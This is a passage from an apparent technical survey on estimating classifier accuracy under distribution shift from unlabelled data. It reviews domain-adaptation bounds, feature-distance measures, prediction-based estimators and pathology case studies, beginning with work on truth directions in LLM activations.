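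The direction from ready-made answers also failed on answers that one of the models generated itself. In a pilot study with 817 examples, it ranked 48% of pairs correctly, no better than chance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, on simple factual tasks, asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct can make the truth direction almost orthogonal to the original one.

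Datasets can have a direction in common even when similarity is low. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise several kinds of false statements. Classifiers trained on one kind sometimes failed on another, but one trained on all kinds together worked well on every kind. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well classifiers transferred, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot explained 98%.

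One of their results resembles the swapped-colours example. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. A classifier trained on these examples ranked only about 28% of pairs of ordinary true and false statements correctly, so it usually ranked them in reverse. These studies show that the link between a direction and the truth can weaken or reverse. However, they do not compare activation histograms, and a new instruction or dataset probably changes many of those too.

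### Why histograms alone cannot determine accuracy

The general argument has three premises.

1. The histograms depend only on the model, the source data and the target inputs.
2. The same target inputs are compatible with different labels.
3. The model's accuracy on the target depends on those labels.

The histograms alone therefore cannot determine the accuracy. The first premise also holds for joint distributions, domain classifiers, sparse autoencoders and the model's own outputs, so the same conclusion applies to them. The third premise is true by definition.

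The second premise is the one open to dispute. Without assumptions about how source and target are related, it holds in an extreme form. The model's predictions on the target data are fixed, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the true labels. In practice, labels are not arbitrary. For example, a new scanner does not change whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. Such knowledge can be a good reason to expect the model to keep working in some cases, but the histograms do not contain it.

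Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, identify the missing information more precisely. For any classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal H$, such as all linear classifiers, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big],$$

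where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on source and target data. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is a relative of the $\mathcal H$-divergence. It takes pairs of classifiers from the family, finds the pair whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains, and doubles that difference. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any one classifier in the family can achieve on both domains.

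Labelled source data give the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both domains give an estimate of the divergence. The joint error depends on target labels, so one has to assume it is small.

In the example of the red and green digits, if classifiers can use only colour, the source error is 0 and the divergence is 0, because both domains are half red and half green. But every such classifier has source and target errors that add up to 1, so $\lambda$, which can't be measured, is 1. The bound on the target error is therefore 1, which is the model's actual target error. If classifiers can also use shape, $\lambda$ is 0, because a classifier that uses only shape is right in both domains. The divergence is now 2, because the colour and shape classifiers always agree on source images and never agree on target images. The bound includes half the divergence, so it is again 1, but the failure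 now appears in the divergence, which can be measured.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound. For a linear classifier on 512 features, with 10,000 inputs per domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 4, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it below 0.1 would take about 29 million inputs per domain. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what affects a hospital's error rate than for calculating it.

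### Similar inputs and an unchanged rule are not enough

Covariate shift cannot replace the assumption about $\lambda$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough together to guarantee successful adaptation.

A version of their example uses patches described only by their brightness. The source patches have the odd values from 1 to 999 and are all normal. The target patches have the even values from 2 to 1,000 and are all tumour. The brightness distributions are almost identical, with a KS distance of 0.002. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because the rule "odd is normal, even is tumour" is correct in both domains. Yet a classifier that learns a single brightness cut-off from the source data will call every patch normal and get almost every target patch wrong.

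No other method can solve the problem with the same data. The target patches could equally well all be normal, which would also be consistent with covariate shift. A method for training classifiers receives the same data in both cases, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. The same reasoning applies to estimating accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of the target patches in one case, it is right on 10% in the other, so any single estimate is off by at least 40 percentage points in one of them.

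Covariate shift and a small joint error do not guarantee a low target error if the source and target inputs differ too much. If the divergence and the joint error are both small, the bound guarantees that a classifier with a low source error also has a low target error, even without covariate shift.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are vastly more possible inputs than samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both domains. Almost any target labels are then consistent with covariate shift, even unrealistic ones that alternate with every step in brightness. Ruling these out requires a further assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar labels.

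### What covariate shift with enough overlap adds

The strongest reply to the general argument is that assuming covariate shift is much more useful when the domains overlap. If every kind of target input also occurs reasonably often in the source, the labelled source data show how likely each label is for each kind. Only one labelling rule is then possible, so the second premise is false.

This makes it possible to estimate the accuracy itself. Suppose 90% of source patches are darkly stained and 10% are faint, and the model is right on 95% of the dark patches and 70% of the faint ones. If the target is 40% dark and 60% faint, and staining is the only relevant difference, the expected accuracy is

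$$0.40 \times 95\% + 0.60 \times 70\% = 80\%.$$

This is the reweighting method from the first section, with a weight of 6 for each faint source patch and 0.44 for each dark one. Large weights make the estimate less precise. If there are 1,000 labelled source patches, the 100 faint ones carry 60% of the total weight, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 265 equally weighted patches. If the source had no faint patches, the method could not estimate the model's accuracy on them. A very small share of faint patches would hardly help, because the labelled sample might include none.

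Histograms can reveal some failures of overlap, such as target activations outside the source range, but they cannot confirm that the overlap is adequate. For example, crowded cells and enlarged nuclei may occur together in the target but only separately in the source, even though each is common there. Separate histograms of the two features would not show this difference.

Even complete overlap does not show that the labelling rule is unchanged. In another of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, with numbers added, each patch has a score, and source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Source patches scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 are normal and the rest are tumour. All target scores lie between 0.9 and 1. A classifier that labels patches below a single cut-off as tumour and those above it as normal does best on the source with a cut-off of 0.7, so it calls every target patch normal.

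If the rule has not changed, all the target patches are tumour and the classifier is wrong every time. Reweighting the source data towards the target would correctly estimate the classifier's accuracy as 0%, and retraining on the reweighted data would fix the classifier. But if the rule has changed and the target patches are normal, the original classifier is always right, and retraining would make it always wrong. The source data and the target inputs are identical in both cases, so more unlabelled patches could not show whether retraining would help.

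*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the rule relating inputs to labels stays the same. A method that reweights by hidden features instead of inputs also requires the relationship between features and labels to stay the same. The red and green digits violate this stronger assumption, although they satisfy covariate shift as images. Their source and target feature distributions match, so every weight is 1 and the method estimates 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is 0%.

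Outside knowledge can support the assumption. For example, if a hospital scans the same slides on two machines, each slide has the same diagnosis on both. Without such knowledge, checking the assumption requires some target labels.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* calculates how many labelled examples are needed for a related task, in which a model can return several possible labels when it is unsure. Suppose there are two classes, and the returned labels must include the correct one for at least 90% of each class, with 95% confidence overall. The proposed method then needs at least 42 labelled target examples of a class before it can ever exclude that class from an answer. If tumours make up 2% of the target patches, finding 42 would take about 2,100 randomly chosen patches.

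## Does a larger shift mean lower accuracy?

The size of a feature shift does not determine a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, but it could still be a useful guide if accuracy usually falls as the shift grows. Researchers who have target labels can check this by measuring the shift without the labels, then using the labels to measure how much accuracy changed.

Stacke and colleagues made this check with their tumour classifiers, which they trained on images from one CAMELYON17 scanner and tested on images from two others. They left the training images unaltered, varied the colours at random, standardised the stains, or used CycleGAN, a network that redraws images in the style of one chosen hospital. The table shows the accuracy of the simpler of their two network designs with three of these four preparations.

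| Training images | Home scanner | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.0% | 51.2% | 78.4% |
| Colours varied | 87.2% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Redrawn by CycleGAN | 94.5% | 83.2% | 80.9% |

Varying the colours reduced the representation shift and cut the accuracy loss on Scanner 2 from 36.8 to 7.0 percentage points. Stacke and colleagues plotted accuracy against representation shift and found a clear negative correlation. The correlation was not perfect, which they expected because accuracy also depends on the fully connected layers after the filters they measured.

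Each point in the plot represents one way of preparing the images, tested on one scanner and averaged over three training runs. With four preparations and three scanners, each network design has only twelve accuracies.

The points also come from several differently trained networks, while a hospital usually has one. A correlation across networks can help someone choose between them, but it does not show that a particular network gets worse as its own shift grows. Suppose network A has shifts of 0.9 and 1.1 on two scanners, with accuracies of 60% and 70%, while network B has shifts of 0.1 and 0.3, with accuracies of 80% and 84%. The correlation between shift and accuracy across all four points is −0.79, even though each network is more accurate on the scanner where its shift is larger.

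Shifts from different networks are also hard to compare because the plain Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of each network's activations. Target accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't show how much accuracy a network has lost relative to the source data. On Scanner 3, the network trained on varied colours and the one trained on CycleGAN images were about equally accurate, but accuracy had dropped from the source scanner by 4.9 points for the first and 13.6 points for the second.

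*Measuring Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to many more types of shift. It reports that representation shift correlated highly with the drop in performance and improved on existing measures of data shift and uncertainty.

### Fréchet Domain Distance

Some of the same researchers later tested representation shift on a harder task. In *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) used models that predict whether a whole slide contains any breast cancer that has spread. These models need only one label per slide. They divide the slide into patches, give each patch an attention score, and rely most on the patches with high scores.

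They trained ten versions of the model on different subsets of 770 CAMELYON slides. The target data was 302 slides from a hospital in another country, which they used to form five target sets: the whole collection, two subsets by type of lymph node operation (sentinel and axillary), and two by type of cancer (ductal and lobular). They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

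For each model, they then correlated the measured shift with the drop in performance across the target sets. A useful measure should have a correlation near 1.

| Measure | Average correlation over ten models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Domain Distance | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Representation shift | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Difference of confidence | −0.29 | 0.46 |

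The last two measures use only predictions. The deep ensemble measure is the combined uncertainty of several separately trained copies of the model, and difference of confidence is the gap between one model's average confidence on source data and on target data. On average, a larger difference of confidence went with higher accuracy rather than lower, but the large standard deviation means that this relationship varied a lot between models.

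The Fréchet distance treats each dataset's features as a multivariate bell curve and compares the two curves:

$$\lVert \mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_S+C_T-2(C_SC_T)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the lists of feature averages, $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far the averages have moved. The other measures changes in how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a single feature, the whole formula reduces to $(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2+(\sigma_S-\sigma_T)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

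Unlike representation shift, the Fréchet distance can detect when features stop occurring together. In the earlier two-feature example, the representation shift is 0 but the Fréchet distance is 1, because the covariance between the features changes from 0.25 to −0.25. The Fréchet distance would still miss the change in the three-feature example, as would any comparison of bell curves.

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of distance. The correlation for the Fréchet distance was 0.49 when it used features averaged over every patch in a slide, 0.61 when it used the model's penultimate layer, and 0.70 when it used the 64 patches with the highest attention scores. The correlation for representation shift rose in the same order, from 0.41 to 0.48 to 0.56. A tumour may fill only a small part of a slide, so an average over all patches mostly describes tissue that has little effect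 on the model's answer. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also tried patches chosen at random, which gave the worst results.

The correlation of 0.70 is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from only five target sets per model. With five independent points, a correlation would have to reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and these five are not independent because one of them is the whole collection, which contains the other four. The researchers also chose to use 64 patches after comparing results for 1 to 128 patches on the same target sets.

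Sample size may also have contributed to the association between larger distances and larger drops in performance. The two sets with the largest drops, lobular (68 slides) and axillary (141 slides), were also the two smallest. Small samples inflate distances, so a measure could have been highest on these two sets even if it detected no real shift.

The models did better on ductal cancer than on their home data, but the distance has no sign, so it cannot show whether a change improved or worsened performance. Whether performance improved can also depend on the metric. On the whole target collection, the Matthews coefficient fell, but the AUC (the share of positive-negative pairs that a model ranks correctly) was 0.89, compared with 0.87 on the home data.

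### One model on many kinds of data

In *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, Vance and Flynn (2024) tested each network on many more target sets. Their networks estimate a person's heart rate from video. They trained networks on each of 21 sets of videos, in which people relax, play games, hold their breath or put a hand in ice water. They tested the networks on the other sets and calculated a separate correlation for each training set.

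One study of heart-rate estimation from video measured shift with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two layers' responses are to the same inputs. It compared every pair of layers in one network, first on source videos and then on target videos, and used the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores as the measure of shift. Larger shifts tended to accompany larger errors in heart rate, with an average correlation of 0.78.

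CKA failed when used in a more obvious way, to compare a layer's features on source videos directly with its features on target videos. The correlation was −0.13, close to zero. CKA compares features input by input, but a source video has no natural match in the target set, so unimportant differences, such as two people's pulses being out of step, outweighed the effect of the shift.

The successful measure had a correlation of only −0.04 for networks trained on videos in which pulsating light shone on people's faces. When the same videos were the target, the other networks showed a large measured shift and a large error. This one extreme target may therefore account for much of the high correlations elsewhere. The 21 sets are also less varied than their number suggests, because 18 of them come from two collections.

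High errors on one set of videos, which shows people startled by a sudden noise, mostly reflect the difficulty of the videos rather than domain shift. Even networks trained on that set were wrong by 14.4 beats per minute on average. To isolate the effect of shift, one would have to subtract the error of a network trained on the same kind of video.

Vance and Flynn also used their measure to choose between networks without target labels. The networks they chose performed 13.9% better than an average choice, which is a useful gain even if the measure cannot predict the error.

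### Large shifts that did no harm

In the COIL-100 example, a clear shift left accuracy unchanged. In a pathology study, two scanners produced similarly large shifts but had opposite effects on accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, which compares an image with short text descriptions and picks the best match. They used it to sort CAMELYON17 patches into tumour and normal, with three hospitals as the reference and two hospitals with other scanners as targets.

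They divided each distance by a baseline, which was the average distance between random batches of the reference data and the whole reference set.

| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | About 25 times the baseline | About 25 times the baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times the baseline | About 270 times the baseline |
| Change in AUC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
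| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference data vary in each direction, was twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better. Half the patches at every hospital contained tumour, so a change in the class mix cannot explain the difference.

Guan and Zhou measured confidence as $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i |p_i-0.5|$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of tumour for patch $i$ and $n$ is the number of patches. This measure is 0 if every $p_i$ is 0.5 and 1 if every $p_i$ is 0 or 1. Confidence changed in the same direction as AUC at both hospitals, and in all 20 batches they drew from each. But batches from the same hospital share a scanner and a stain, so the 40 batches are evidence from only two shifts.

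In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared harmful and harmless shifts on a larger scale, testing two prior-fitted networks (PFNs) on 14 shifts. A PFN is a model for tabular data that reads labelled examples as part of its input and classifies new rows without further training. Seven of the shifts involved ordinary tables, such as bank or hospital records, and the other seven used features that other networks had extracted from images or text. Seven of the 14 shifts counted as harmful, meaning that accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points.

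They set each detector to raise an alarm on 5% of batches when nothing had changed, then gave it batches of 128 target inputs. The table shows how often the joint test MMD and their own detector, CALD, raised an alarm on some of these shifts. The CALD results are for TabICL, one of the two models.

| Target data | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD alarms | CALD alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
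| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 46% | 3% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 68% | 99% |
| UCI Heart | −15.6 | 100% | 71% |

MMD flagged every batch from five of the seven harmless shifts, including one where accuracy rose by more than nine points. It flagged batches from CIFAR-10.1 less consistently, even though accuracy there fell by 12.4 points.

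CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled source sample. If the new batch resembles the source data, these goals conflict and errors on the labelled sample grow. If the batch is different, the model can meet both goals, so CALD raises an alarm when errors on the labelled sample are unusually small. CALD distinguished harmful from harmless shifts better than the other methods did, but it still raised false alarms on every Bank Marketing batch. The researchers chose a learning rate for each dataset partly from data they knew had shifted, although a fixed rate gave similar average results.

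Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no detector that measures only the features can track accuracy loss perfectly. If the labelling rule stays the same, accuracy changes only when the share of inputs that the model gets wrong changes, but a feature distance also responds to movement among the inputs that the model gets right.

For example, suppose a tumour classifier is always right on fat and healthy lymph tissue and always wrong on a rare kind of cell. In the source data, 45% of patches are fat, 45% are lymph tissue and 10% are the rare cells, so accuracy is 90%. If fat rises to 85% in the target data and lymph tissue falls to 5%, the mix has shifted by 40 percentage points, but accuracy is still 90%. If fat and lymph tissue each fall to 35% instead and the rare cells rise to 30%, the mix has shifted by only 20 points, but accuracy falls to 70%.

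Larger shifts can still go with lower accuracy when the kind of shift stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues gradually increased a target set's share of unusual bird photographs, such as ones with misleading backgrounds, and CALD separated source and target batches better as accuracy fell. In a simulation, CALD hardly responded to a small harmless shift but did respond to larger ones. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether larger shifts are worse if one varies the strength of a single shift and the other compares different kinds.

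### Estimating accuracy from the predictions

Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities instead of its hidden features. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures of this kind. Some measure confidence, others measure how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes, and the rest combine the two.

One of the combined measures is the nuclear norm. If a model classifies $n$ images into $k$ classes, its probabilities form a table $P$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns. The measure is

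$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, which are large when the rows are confident and point to different classes. With 100 images and two classes, the result is 1 if the model is certain about every image and assigns half to each class. It falls to 0.71 if the model is certain that every image belongs to the same class, and to 0.5 if every probability is 50%. Average confidence would be 100% in both of the first two cases, so it could not tell them apart.

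The researchers tested five models on 95 altered versions of ImageNet, made by applying 19 corruptions, such as blur, at five strengths. For each model, they measured how much of the variation in accuracy a straight line could explain ($R^2$). In a separate experiment, they ranked 45 models on a CAMELYON17 target set and compared the ranking with the models' true accuracies. The table also includes average thresholded confidence, Garg and colleagues' method, which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions above a confidence threshold chosen on labelled source data.

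| Measure | $R^2$, average of five models | $R^2$, ConvNeXt only | Rank correlation, 45 pathology models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The two confidence measures were almost useless for ranking the pathology models, although average thresholded confidence ranked models very well on several ImageNet variants. Confidence worked at both hospitals in Guan and Zhou's study but failed in the study by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, so success on one pathology task is weak evidence that it will work on another.

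If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the datasets, predictions from the line still have errors with a standard deviation of about 3 points when $R^2$ is 0.98. When $R^2$ is 0.88, the standard deviation of the errors is about 7 points.

The nuclear norm also became unreliable in tests by Deng and colleagues when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common class. In a pathology dataset with 10% tumour patches, this ratio is 11%. A perfect and fully confident classifier would then score 0.89, compared with 1 if half the patches were tumour. A change in the class mix therefore changes the score even if the classifier makes no mistakes. In the same tests, average confidence stayed closely related to accuracy at every level of imbalance.

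*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model as a partly independent check. Its method, FRAP, uses CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions.

1. Run both models on the unlabelled target images, and rescale CLIP's probabilities to match the first model's as closely as possible.
2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident.
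3. Score how well the first model's probabilities agree with this average.
4. On labelled source data, find the threshold for which the share of images scoring below it equals the first model's error rate. The share of target images below the same threshold is the estimated error.

Across 18 settings, which included handwritten digits, satellite images and corrupted photographs, FRAP's estimates missed the true error rate by an average of 6.53 percentage points. The next best method missed by 6.72, average thresholded confidence by 8.45 and difference of confidence by 12.70. FRAP was best in six of the 18 settings. On handwritten digits, it missed by 12.42 points, compared with 1.96 for difference of confidence.

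It is unclear how much CLIP's outside knowledge contributes. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average miss rose only to 8.10 points, still below the 10.32 points from treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels. Much of the method's success may therefore come from the first model's own probabilities and the threshold.

### Turning a distance into an accuracy estimate

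A Wasserstein distance of 0.3 does not correspond to a fixed accuracy. Estimating accuracy from distance requires labelled datasets that have shifted from the source by different amounts. An analyst can measure each dataset's distance from the source and the model's accuracy on it, fit a line or curve, and read off the expected accuracy at the distance of the new, unlabelled dataset. The source domain alone is not enough, because it gives the accuracy at only one distance.

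The new shift must also resemble the ones used to fit the line. Suppose a vendor had calibrated PathGen-CLIP using the reference hospitals and the first new hospital in Guan and Zhou's study. At that new hospital, the Wasserstein distance was 25 times the baseline and the AUC fell by 0.25. The second new hospital had about the same distance, so the line would predict about the same loss. But the AUC rose slightly there, so the prediction would be wrong by almost 0.3. A line fitted to the Mahalanobis distance would predict an even larger loss.

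A few calibration datasets are not enough, even if all are relevant. Suppose accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, and distance and accuracy have an absolute correlation of 0.70. With five labelled hospitals, a standard 95% prediction interval for a new hospital at the average distance extends about 14 points either way. Ignoring distance and predicting the average accuracy widens this only slightly, to about 15 points either way. With 30 labelled hospitals, the interval extends about 8 points either way using distance and about 10 without it.

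Few people have labelled data from 30 hospitals, so one alternative is to make shifted datasets by altering labelled source images. Blurring a tumour patch or changing its tint doesn't change the label, at least until the damage is severe. Deng and colleagues fitted their lines to artificially corrupted images, then checked them on real datasets, such as sketches and a new collection of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles. Predictions from the nuclear norm stayed close to the line, while those from average thresholded confidence and difference of confidence were further off on the sketches and everyday objects.

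They did this with prediction scores, so their result does not show that a line fitted to feature distances would transfer as well. Artificial changes also cover only the shifts someone thought to include. Blur and tint, for example, may imitate a new scanner but not patients with a rarer type of cancer.

A good way to test a calibration is to leave out a whole kind of shift, fit the line to the rest, and see how well it predicts accuracy on the kind left out. Leaving out a single dataset is too easy a test. If the calibration includes five strengths of blur, a line fitted to four of them will probably predict accuracy on the fifth, but that does not show how well it would predict accuracy on a new stain.

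Each model needs its own line relating shift to accuracy, because the same shift may reduce another network's accuracy less. The new dataset should also have about as many independent inputs as the calibration sets and a similar mix of classes.

Dombrowski and colleagues advise re-evaluating a model's performance whenever its data have drifted, and a small labelled sample from the target may measure it more accurately than any of these estimates. If a model is right on 80% of target images, an estimate from 24 randomly chosen images, each from a different patient so that they are independent, is off by about 6.5 percentage points on average, the same as FRAP's average error. With 100 such images, the average error is about 3 points.
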